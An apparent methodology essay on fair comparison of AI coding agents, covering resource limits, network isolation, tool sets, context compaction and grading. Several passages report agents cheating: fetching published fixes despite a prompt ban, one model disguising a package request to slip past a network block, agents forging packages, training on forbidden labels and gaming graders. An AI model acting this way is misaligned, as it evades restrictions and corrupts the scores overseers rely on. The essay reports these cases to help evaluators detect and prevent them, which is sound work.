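The host reserves a guaranteed allocation of memory for a container and terminates the container if its memory use exceeds a kill limit. If both are set to 4 GB, the host terminates a container that normally uses 3.5 GB when its use briefly rises to 4.1 GB. With a kill limit of 12 GB, the same container keeps running.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) began with Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, and Anthropic's cluster used that amount as both the guaranteed allocation and the limit above which a container was killed. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard used a more lenient sandbox provider that let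 containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% without a cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

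Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate didn't change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the trials that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Between three times and no cap, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a pass, more than 2 points of the rise would be unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding test suites.

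A task that involves fitting a Bayesian network (a model of how variables depend on one another) shows how a memory limit can favor one approach. Some models start by installing Python's standard data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only what comes with Python, which works under either limit. A tight limit therefore favors economical solutions, while a generous one also lets heavier solutions succeed. Both are reasonable to test, but a score means little if readers don't know which limit applied.

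Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction, but of varying size, with its other models. It didn't rigorously test other companies' models. Gupta and colleagues tested 13 models from four companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its time and memory limits. Removing the limits raised scores by 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 11.9 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 trailed GPT-5.2-codex by 6.1 points with the limits and led it by 0.9 without them, but each score has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so the reversal could be due to chance. The researchers removed both kinds of limit together, so the gains can't be credited to memory alone.

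The effect is smaller where tasks need less memory. In Anthropic's test on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, giving containers five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed resource level and a kill limit for every task. The limit should be high enough to prevent accidental crashes but low enough that scores differ from those at the guaranteed level only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount. It puts the spread in scores at just under 2 points even across moderate settings, and advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the resource settings are known to match.

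Buchanan and colleagues start instead from what a task's reference solution and tests use. When the task's resources are too tight, they generally allow at least 1.5 times that amount. This ensures that a known solution fits, but an agent with a heavier approach may need much more.

A bigger host can even make a task harder. Some build and test programs start one job for each processor they detect, and inside a container they may detect every processor on the host. In one Terminal-Bench task, parallel builds ran out of memory until Z.ai limited the number of visible processors. Dan and colleagues found a test program that started up to 128 workers for small test files and crashed, so they limited it to four. Containers on the same host can also slow each other down. Gupta and colleagues noticed that containers running at the same time shared the network bandwidth, so packages took longer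 to download and agents had less time for the task.

### Agents that look up the answer

Most SWE-bench tasks have a published fix on GitHub. Liu and Han searched the tool calls from their early runs, which had web access, for signs that the agent had fetched it. The DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the fix in 312 of 439 trials. In 152 of these they cited the task's own issue or pull-request number (a pull request is a proposed change to the code), and in all but two they went on to edit a file. The Claude models had fetched it in only 4 of 445 trials, so comparing the two groups would have meant comparing agents that usually looked up the answer with agents that almost never did.

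Among scored DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The agents chose when to search, so some of this 25-point gap may reflect the kinds of task they searched on rather than the benefit of finding the fix. Dan and colleagues give more direct evidence from a leading model that had copied the published solution word for word on 351 tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The 114 lost passes amount to 16 points on the 731-task benchmark, although chance alone would have turned some passes into failures on a rerun.

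This is why Liu and Han replaced the ban in their prompt with a network block and discarded all the pass rates from the earlier runs. Agents that ignore an instruction gain an advantage over those that follow it, whereas a network block applies to all of them. The safest version is an allowlist, which permits connections only to named addresses, because a blocklist of known code sites can miss a copy of the project elsewhere. Dan and colleagues allowed only the model's address. In one trial, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to that address, and the system refused it.

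Blocking the sandbox's internet access doesn't affect search tools that run on a model provider's servers, so the evaluator has to turn those off separately. A local copy of a package registry can also expose the fix if it includes newer releases of the project that the agent is repairing.

Blocking the network also disables tools that agents legitimately need. OpenCode downloads ripgrep, the program behind its search tools, the first time it uses it, so those tools fail offline. Liu and Han therefore installed ripgrep in advance and kept the results without it as a check. On the 45 hardest tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, OpenCode scored 11 points lower without ripgrep, a difference too small to detect reliably with 45 tasks. On the larger set, the score changed by about 2 points without ripgrep, up for one Qwen model and down for the other. The effect on the score is therefore uncertain, but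 without ripgrep the comparison would have tested a partly broken product.

Some tasks can't run offline. Liu and Han dropped eight SWE-bench tasks whose tests call a public website, and found only 53 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 whose reference solutions work without a network. Dan and colleagues instead allowed network access during setup and grading but not while the agent worked, because 32 of their tasks download packages during testing. Agents that couldn't download a package sometimes forged one, which affects how the grader should treat their work.

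### The model's server as part of the environment

The model usually runs outside the sandbox, on a server that other customers may be using. If its replies slow down, the agent completes fewer steps before a time limit. Gupta and colleagues saw slow replies and repeated requests use up time on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect. *cua-speedrun* warns that its timings reflect the providers' speeds during testing.

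The harness can also affect the server's speed. On Liu and Han's own machines, each Claude Code step took about twice as long as an OpenCode step because Claude Code's requests made poorer use of the server's cache of earlier text, so they gave Claude Code a longer time limit. They then reran OpenCode on the hard tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and the longer limit. Timeouts fell from 12 to none, but passes rose only from 31 to 32 of 89 trials, so the shorter limit doesn't explain why OpenCode did worse with that model.

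Claude Code reaches models from other companies through a compatibility layer, software that translates between its request format and theirs. A poor translation would look like a weakness of the harness. Liu and Han tested for this with Claude Opus 5.5, which needs no translation in any of the three harnesses. If the layer had been hurting Claude Code's results, Claude Code should have done clearly better with this model. Its lead was small at most, which makes a large penalty unlikely, but testing one model can't rule out a faulty translation for another.

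The provider can also change what a model name refers to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. Product drift occurred when DeepSeek's API name began serving V4.1-Flash instead of V4-Flash. In either case, the evaluator sends the same name and nothing in the reply reveals the change. Faults can have a similar effect. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests.

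These changes are hard to detect from outside. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a method that uses the replies to eight test questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. But identifying the model doesn't show that its configuration is the same as last week's. Repeating a whole benchmark every day would be more informative, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that a project doing this for five APIs stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

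### How to check a workspace

An evaluator can catch most of these problems before paying for a full run:

1. Build each image once and refer to it by its digest, a code computed from the image's contents. A label such as "latest" can point to a different image tomorrow. Include the packages that the task needs, since a digest doesn't fix anything downloaded later.
2. Remove later commits, branches and tags from the repository, then try to display the commit that contains the published fix. The attempt should fail.
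3. Install every harness on every image and have it search, edit and run a test with the network set as it will be during the trial. This would have caught both the missing procps and the missing ripgrep.
4. From inside the container, request a page from GitHub and a reply from the model. Only the second should work. After the run, search the transcripts for successful downloads as well.
5. Run the reference solution and an empty solution through the grader. The reference solution should pass every task and the empty one should fail every task, as Dan and colleagues confirmed for their 642 tasks. Repeat this just before the comparison and again afterward. Buchanan and colleagues found that inexpensive AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, while every case of drift broke the reference solution.
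6. Set the guaranteed allocation, the kill limit and the number of visible processors explicitly, and use the same values for every agent. Record every container that the host kills. Roughly 27% of the trials that Buchanan and colleagues collected for their analysis of failures had ended in infrastructure errors, and how to score such trials is a separate decision.
7. Start every trial in a new container with a new settings folder for the harness. Otherwise an agent might find files, caches or notes from an earlier attempt.
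8. Run the agents in alternation, with the tasks in random order, and spread the trials over several days to guard against slow periods and silent model updates. If the agents share a host, limit how many containers run at once, because one agent's heavy builds could slow another's trials.

A task can pass these checks and still have too little memory for some approaches, because an agent's solution may need far more than the reference solution. To find out whether the limits affect the comparison, the evaluator can rerun a sample of tasks with both agents at a higher kill limit and see whether the gap between their scores changes.

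## What counts as the same tools and the same memory of the task

Two agents in matching workspaces may still be able to do different things, because the harness determines which tools the model can call and how much of its earlier work it can still read. Evaluators often compare tools by comparing lists, but a list shows only which tools a harness offers, not what the agent can do with them or does with them.

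### Tools offered, tools usable and tools used

Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The number of tools ranged from none in Aider, where the user navigates, to 37 in Moatless Tools. Yet every agent that lets the model act on its own can read, search, edit and execute code. A shell alone can do all four. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, point out that most of Claude Code's file tools duplicate shell commands such as `cat`, `grep` and `find`, except the edit tool, because replacing an exact piece of text is awkward in a shell.

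Two agents can have the same abilities even if their tool lists differ. Liu and Han removed tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on their 45 hardest tasks.

| Claude Code with | Tasks passed out of 45, by run |
|---|---|
| all its usual tools | 36, 35, 35 |
| no file-editing tools | 36, 37 |
| no shell | 34 |

Without the editing tools, the model changed files through the shell. Without the shell, it could edit files but not run tests, and it still came within one task of the lowest unmodified run. It wrote about twice as much reasoning as usual, perhaps to work out what it would otherwise have checked by running the code. It may also have remembered some of the published fixes, which would make testing less necessary. With only 45 tasks, a loss of several points could go unnoticed.

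Identical tool lists don't guarantee equal abilities either. OpenCode still lists its search tools when the program they depend on is missing, and a model may be unable to use a tool that works. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which they could change one part at a time. They ran four models once per task, with either eight tools (including a shell) or the shell as the only way to work on the files.

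| Pass rate (%), eight tools → shell only | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 → 10.2 | 13.5 → 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 → 42.4 | 28.1 → 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 → 69.4 | 44.9 → 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 → 45.4 | 37.1 → 43.8 |

The smallest model kept calling tools that had been removed, and 66% of its shell-only trials on Terminal-Bench ended after such a call. The largest Nemotron model did slightly better with the shell alone, at about half the cost on SWE-bench Verified. Mistral scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench Verified with the shell alone, and a third of those trials ended without an edit. Its gain on Terminal-Bench is not statistically significant.

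Removing the tools also removed some instructions, a rule that the model must read a file before changing it, and an automatic error check after each edit. The table therefore compares two complete interfaces, and having fewer tools may not be why Mistral did worse.

How an agent uses its tools depends on the task and the rest of the harness. With all eight tools, Mistral took 72% of its actions through the shell on Terminal-Bench but 40% on SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator can record such differences but shouldn't try to remove them, because choosing tools is part of the ability being tested.

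### One code tool against the usual set

Yang, Yu and Desell tested agents with three sets of tools. The first was the agent's default set. The second, the shell condition, removed the editing tools but kept the shell and the tools for reading and searching. In the third, the code-only condition, the agent had a single tool that ran Python and shell code and kept its variables between calls. The tasks were 93 computations, in areas such as data engineering and machine learning, and 100 repairs from SWE-bench. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, three times per task in each condition.

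The table compares the code-only condition with the cheaper of the other two, which was the shell condition for computations and the default set for repairs.

| Code-only condition compared with its cheaper rival | Pass rate (points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computations | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Codex CLI, computations | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Claude Code, repairs | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
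| Codex CLI, repairs | +0.3 | −19.9% |

None of the differences in pass rate is significant, and Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that the choice of tools changes the steps an agent takes and the cost, but not the answer. This slightly overstates their result, because they ran no equivalence test and used two capable models. Fan and colleagues' smallest model lost more than half its passes when it had only a shell.

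The costs differ for reasons specific to each agent. On repairs, GPT-5.5 combined several lookups in one script, which reduced its tool calls from 22.9 to 17.1 per trial while the number of model calls stayed about the same. It also printed less text at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't combine its calls, and it wrote 40% more output because it had to write every edit as a script. On the 49 repairs that Claude Code usually passed in all three conditions, its extra cost fell to 4%, so most of the 14% came from harder tasks.

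The researchers also enforced the restriction differently in the two agents. Claude Code can switch tools off at launch, but Codex CLI has no switch for its patch tool, so the researchers told the model not to use it. In the runs they audited, the model mostly complied, using the tool 7 times in the shell condition and 4 times in the code-only condition, against 344 times with the default set. But the instruction also gave the restricted versions of Codex CLI a different prompt, which could account for part of the 20% saving.

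### How much of its earlier work the model can read

A harness can resend earlier steps only until they fill the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Each harness therefore needs a policy for handling older steps.

The simplest policy is to end the trial when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. mini-SWE-agent does this, though it trims very long outputs as they arrive. With Qwen3.8-27B, this policy ended 11 of Liu and Han's 45 hard trials. Only 3 of those 11 tasks passed in either of the other harnesses, so stopping probably prevented few passes.

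Another policy, masking, shortens or removes old tool output by a fixed rule. The third is compaction, or summarizing the history. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes summarization as the default in current products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Many harnesses combine methods. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex uses only summaries, while Claude Code first tries methods that take less compute, such as compressing large tool outputs.

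Two harnesses that both compact, or summarize, their context can do so at very different token counts. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code typically compacted at about 168,000 tokens, whereas OpenCode is set to compact at 78,000. For the Qwen models, Liu and Han adjusted Claude Code so that both harnesses compacted at about 78,000.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, measured the effect such a policy can have by comparing two configurations of one harness, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The control kept the whole conversation and stopped when the context window was full. The treatment started to shorten old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the four newest results intact and kept only the beginning and end of long older ones, with tighter limits as they aged.

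| Window (tokens) | Tasks solved, control | Tasks solved, treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, 34 tasks passed only with the treatment and 5 only with the control (p < 0.0001). The same settings also raised the totals of three other models, from 22 to 53, from 16 to 25 and from 32 to 54.

Besides shortening old output, the treatment sent a reminder when the model repeated itself or stalled, and it corrected or blocked certain commands. In the smallest window, shortening occurred in 140 of the 169 trials, command corrections in 117 and reminders in 31. The treatment still included the reminders and corrections in the widest window, where space was plentiful, but it had no advantage there. This suggests that shortening produced most of the benefit, but doesn't prove it, because Lewis ran each task once per configuration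 and tested the windows at different times.

Much of the gain came from the model being able to keep working. It took 6,517 steps in total with the treatment, twice as many as with the control. The smallest context window is also tiny by current standards. Claude Code's first request to GLM-5.3-Flash is about 17,000 tokens, which would nearly fill it.

Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with four ways of managing the history. On SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token window, the pass rate was 35.7 points higher for the managed versions than for an unmanaged one, averaged over the models. The advantage fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. Over the same range, the share of unmanaged trials that overflowed fell from 79% to 9%.

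Using any of the methods mattered much more than which one was used. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) likewise found that masking matched or beat summaries on a small set of SWE-bench tasks. Fan and colleagues also tried storing the removed output and giving the model a tool to retrieve it. The tool didn't raise the pass rate, and in 36 of the 64 settings that included it, no model called it.

A compaction method that is harmless for one model can hurt another. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied compaction inside OpenCode on much longer tasks. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 when the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. Claude Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.4's scores hardly changed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before each summary lowered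 GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt the other two models. These figures are rough because the researchers used three papers and ran each twice per configuration.

Summaries can also lose part of the task. In ProgramBench, the first message contains three rules: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues found that about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Agents that start with identical instructions can finish with different ones, depending on how often their harnesses summarize. Fan and colleagues' harness prevents this by always keeping the original task text. A network block can enforce the internet ban even if the summary omits it.

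### When a reply is cut off

OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B shows how hard it can be to trace such a gap to one component. The suspected cause is the output cap, which limits the length of a single reply. When a reply hits the cap, Claude Code sends a message asking the model to continue, and OpenCode doesn't.

In Liu and Han's setup, each reply was capped at 32,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. When Qwen reasoned for too long, its reply was cut off before it could request a tool. Claude Code sent its message after 64 of its 66 cut-off replies, and only one of its trials ended at the cap. Of the 34 OpenCode trials that ended at the cap, 32 left the code unchanged, after a median of only 11 steps. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen never wrote a reply longer than 13,000 tokens, so the cap had no effect.

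To test whether the missing message caused the deficit, Liu and Han gave OpenCode the exact wording Claude Code uses and reran 41 tasks that it had failed with a cut-off reply or no edits. The pass rate was 63% with the message and 59% without it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.29). Many tasks passed without the message, even though OpenCode had failed all of them before, because the replies that run into the cap vary from run to run. The new message was needed in only 15% of trials.

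Raising the cap to 131,000 tokens had a larger effect, adding 13 passes over 146 trials in the rerun of 73 affected tasks described earlier. OpenCode did better on 18 tasks and worse on 8, a difference just short of statistical significance.

Even taken at face value, this gain closes only part of OpenCode's deficit, about 1.5 points when spread over two runs of all 445 tasks. The effect may be larger, because other tasks could also hit the cap in a new run. In a different calculation, Liu and Han leave out every task on which either harness hit a limit or lost its trial to a fault. OpenCode's deficit then falls from 9.2 to 4.6 points against mini-SWE-agent and from 7.9 to 3.4 against Claude Code. The cap is probably one cause, but several points remain unexplained.

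### What a test of one component can show

OpenCode and Claude Code differ in their tools, instructions, compaction and handling of long replies, so swapping one for the other couldn't have identified the cap as a cause. Changing the cap inside OpenCode could, because everything else stayed the same. This method requires changing only one part at a time. Lewis's treatment combined three changes, so their effects can't be separated, and a comparison like Starace's, where the harnesses differed in both tools and loops, has the same problem.

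A component may be essential even if removing it on its own makes no difference. Liu and Han found that Claude Code did about as well without its editing tools, or without its shell, as it did with both. Removing both would have left the model with no way to change a file. Each can replace the other, so removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) addresses this problem by testing all 32 combinations of five harness components.

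A component's effect can also depend on the model. Fan and colleagues tested a written plan that the harness shows the model at every step. On SWE-bench Verified, the plan raised Nemotron-3 30B's score from 13.6% to 25.2%. It lowered Nemotron-3 550B's score from 67.8% to 65.8%, which could be chance, and cut the cost by 30%. An evaluator who tested only the small model would recommend the plan for its accuracy, but its main benefit for the large model was the lower cost. To find out whether a component affects the gap between two models, an evaluator has to run both models with and without it.

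## Whether the grade means the same thing for every agent

Comparing pass rates makes sense only if equally good work gets the same grade whichever agent did it. This condition, called measurement equivalence, can fail even when a single grader applies fixed rules to all the work. The grade may depend on the format of the answer, an agent may raise its score by breaking a rule of the task, or trials may end abnormally, leaving the evaluator to decide how to count them.

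A grader that passes everything satisfies this condition but is useless, so the grade also has to rise with the quality of the work. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) call a grader with this second property criterion-valid.

### Grading the report instead of the work

They found that the grader of their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, had neither property. In ComtradeBench, an agent downloads pages of simulated trade records from an unreliable server, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the rest with a report on its work. The grader checked the format of the submission and the details in the report, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648. A submission with correct records lost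 0.398 when its report contradicted them.

This problem also affected real agents. Seven models each attempted the same task five times, in a harness that left all the work to the model. The last column below shows the score for the records themselves, where 1 means all the correct records and no others.

| Average score | Original grader | Records compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
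| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Four models delivered perfect records every time, but the original grader scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher than GPT-5 by 18 points. It also gave Llama more than half marks, although Llama submitted no correct records.

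The benchmark's standard harness hid these differences. It retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the result itself, so the data submitted for all seven models was identical and they tied under both ways of grading. This is the double confound of the title. A better grader shows no differences if the harness does this work, and a poor grader produces misleading differences if the models do it themselves. The argument is sound for anyone comparing models, but a buyer could be quite happy with a harness that gets perfect records out of a weak model.

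Few benchmarks seem to have such a poor grader. The researchers classified the graders of nine benchmarks, partly by reading their code, and only ComtradeBench's mainly checked form. Six checked the outcome. One of these was for τ-bench, which simulates conversations with a company's customers. Its grader compares the final database with the correct one, and when the researchers replayed a successful trial with one database entry altered, the score fell from 1 to 0. But an agent that does nothing passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks require no change to the database and no particular answer.

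τ-bench comes with four harnesses, and the researchers ran three models in each, once on the same 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o's score ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 depending on the harness, a gap of four tasks, and the order of the models changed as well. But when they reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling harness with nothing changed, its score went from 0.733 to 0.867. Two tasks had flipped, which is half the largest gap between harnesses. GPT-4o's gap rests on eight tasks with different results, split six to two (p = 0.29). The researchers present these scores as estimates, yet they also conclude that the harness accounts for more of the variation than the model does. One trial per task can't establish that.

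### The format of the answer

A grader that checks the right thing can still reject good work submitted in the wrong form. More than two-thirds of the patches from the minimal Claw-SWE-Bench adapter failed because of their form, whether or not the fix was good.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied how format affects results on safety benchmarks, most of which use multiple-choice questions. The study collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112 of them. The questions tested for social bias, common false beliefs, poorly judged refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds). Each model answered directly and in three harnesses. One was ReAct. In another, a second copy of the model criticized the first answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each in a separate call and combined the results.

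On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. But map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question, so the calls that worked on the parts received an open question instead of a multiple-choice one. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, while Llama 4 Maverick recovered none.

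A separate experiment gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. The open form raised scores by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on false beliefs and 4.8 on bias, and lowered them by 9.2 on a general knowledge test. It also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often, from GPT-5.2 in multiple-choice form (57%, against 42% for Claude Opus 4.6) to Opus in open form (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2).

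Within each format, the harness made hardly any difference. On the multiple-choice questions, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100, both when asked directly and in a harness that asked each question three times and combined the answers. On the open questions, they gave 843 when asked directly and 837 in the harness.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that harnesses don't matter, because the experiment used a mild harness in which every call received the whole question. In the main study, the critic didn't change the format, but it lowered the share of correct answers from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions whose passage contained the answer. Gains elsewhere offset most of this drop in the overall average. Map-reduce likewise hardly changed the average sycophancy score, because it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

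The gaps between formats also reflect a change of grader. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open ones.

The amount an agent writes can also affect its grade. An early version of Gringras's study detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can mistake an agent's long reasoning for partial compliance. The study later used a language model as the judge instead. With the phrase search, four of its five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated.

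An evaluator can check for such problems by submitting a known correct solution and a known wrong one through each agent's route to the grader, in the form that agent would use. Each solution should get the same grade on every route.

### Rule-breaking that raises the score

In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven highest-scoring runs. Five trained on a file of labelled flights that the agents were supposed to use only to check their progress, and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five computed features from the whole batch of flights to be predicted, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

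The grader worked correctly. No run had access to the hidden flights, and the programs trained on extra data probably did predict better, but the agents that used that data had an easier task than the others.

The ten runs barely changed the spread between the averages, but they changed the order. With GLM-5.3 Flash, OpenCode averages 0.7400 and Hermes 0.7379 over the runs that followed the rules. Over all runs, Hermes leads 0.7427 to 0.7417, because five of its runs broke the rules and only one of OpenCode's did. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but including the runs that broke the rules would change the winner on a leaderboard.

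Scores do not reliably identify such runs. The researchers tried a screen that flags a run if its best score on the checking file is more than 0.03 above its score on the hidden flights. It would have excluded two legitimate runs and missed two that had trained on the wrong file. They relied instead on two programs that examined the code from every run. One traced where the labels went, and the other traced which statistics came from the batch. The researchers then read every flagged case and cleared seven, four of which were tracing errors. This method finds only the kinds of violation that someone thought to look for.

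They recommend preventing violations where possible. An evaluator can make training on the labels impossible by keeping them behind an interface that returns only a score. To catch the other violation, the evaluator can change the rest of the batch and see whether a flight's prediction changes.

Many violations leave traces only in the transcript, the log of what the agent wrote and did. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how the center searches for these violations. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built a tool on Inspect that uses language models to review them. The tool found some agents that had obtained the solution and others that had gamed the grader. People at CAISI then checked each case of successful cheating that the tool reported.

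How an evaluator scores trials in which an agent cheated can decide the comparison. Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 20 hard ones by cheating and fails the rest, while agent B passes 65 honestly. A leads 80 to 65 if the cheated passes count, but trails 60 to 65 if they are scored as failures.

| Treatment of the 20 trials | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 80% | 65% |
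| Exclude | 75% | 65% |
| Count as failures | 60% | 65% |

Excluding the trials still rewards A, because it removes the hard tasks from A's total. Counting the trials as failures removes the reward but may understate A's ability, since A might have solved some of the tasks honestly. The model that had copied published fixes from GitHub still solved most of those tasks once GitHub was blocked.

If the task stated the rule, a violation should count as a failure, and the evaluator should also publish the number of violations because buyers will care about them. If the task didn't state the rule, the task is partly at fault. CAISI advises evaluators to close such loopholes and put clear rules in the prompt. Both agents then need a new run. A score like the one for flight delays has no natural failing grade, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report the average over compliant runs together with the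 share of runs that complied. Even a few violations can matter. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in which the evaluation group METR found cheating in 7 of 164 attempts. Counting those attempts would have put the model well beyond human experts.

### Trials that end abnormally

How an evaluator scores crashes can reverse a ranking, even without any cheating. Suppose agent A passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and crashes on 10, while agent B passes 63, fails 37 and never crashes. If crashes count as failures, B leads by 63% to 60%. If the evaluator excludes them, A has passed 60 of 90 tasks, or 66.7%, and leads instead.

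But the two scores now cover different tasks. Suppose the ten tasks A crashed on were hard, and B passed only two of them. Then B passed 61 of the other 90, or 67.8%, and is ahead again.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, distinguish task success from what they call valid completion, which means that a trial ends normally and leaves something the grader can assess, whether or not the work is correct. They ran four models in four harnesses on up to six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task. One benchmark consisted of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which Liu and Han also used. In 25 of its 2,880 trials, the agent solved the issue but the trial ended abnormally.

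Ten of those 25 came from MiniMax M3 in the DeepAgents harness. The table compares this pairing with the same model in Codex CLI. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| MiniMax M3, 180 trials per harness | DeepAgents | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid completions | 86 | 127 |
| Passes | 56 | 55 |
| Passes that were also valid completions | 46 | 55 |
| Passes as a share of all trials | 31.1% | 30.6% |
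| Valid passes as a share of all trials | 25.6% | 30.6% |
| Valid passes as a share of valid completions | 53.5% | 43.3% |

The same 360 trials can therefore show a tie, a 5-point lead for Codex CLI or a 10-point lead for DeepAgents. The last figure is the hardest to defend, because it ignores more than half of the DeepAgents trials. The choice between the other two depends on how the agent will be used. A developer who inspects the repository after a crash can still benefit from a correct fix, so every pass should count. An automated system that discards the output of crashed agents benefits only from the valid passes.

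Valid completion is weak evidence of good work. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, Kimi K2.7 validly completed every trial in Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. In OpenCode, it validly completed 88% of trials and scored 70.

The harness can also determine whether a mistake ends the trial. If a model writes a malformed tool request in τ-bench, the tool-calling harness ends the trial, while the ReAct harness lets it continue. A buyer would want the score to reflect that difference, but it shouldn't be mistaken for a difference between models. The difference between harnesses doesn't explain the results of the small τ-bench test, in which the ReAct harness had the lowest score with all three models even though it lets trials continue after this mistake.

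Answers that the grader can't read pose the same problem as crashes. In Gringras's study, 3.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers were unreadable in ReAct, compared with 1.0% when it answered directly. ReAct lowered the model's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if the evaluator drops them. The choice can have a much larger effect. In Starace's study, the choice of how to treat a software fault doubled a gap from 14 points to 28.

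### Deciding what to exclude before seeing the results

An evaluator who has seen the scores can usually find a reasonable argument for the treatment that favors a preferred agent. The safest course is to write the rule down beforehand and to keep every scheduled trial in the denominator unless the rule removes it. One possible rule is:

| What happened | How to count the trial |
|---|---|
| The agent hit a limit, stopped early or crashed | Grade whatever it left, and count it as a failure if there is nothing to grade |
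| The host or the provider failed, or the wrong model answered | Rerun it, up to a fixed number of times |
| The grader crashed or misread the answer | Repair the grader and regrade the saved work of every agent |
| The agent broke a stated rule | Count it as a failure and report the violation |
| No usable result after the permitted reruns | Drop the task for every agent and report how many were lost |

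Whether a failure counts against the agent sometimes depends on the purpose of the comparison. If a buyer is comparing finished products, a crash caused by a harness bug counts against the agent. If the comparison is between two models in the same harness, the evaluator should fix the bug and rerun both. When the host kills a container, the cause may be the agent's own memory use or another container on the same machine. Whoever classifies these failures should use the error logs, without seeing the grade or the agent's name.

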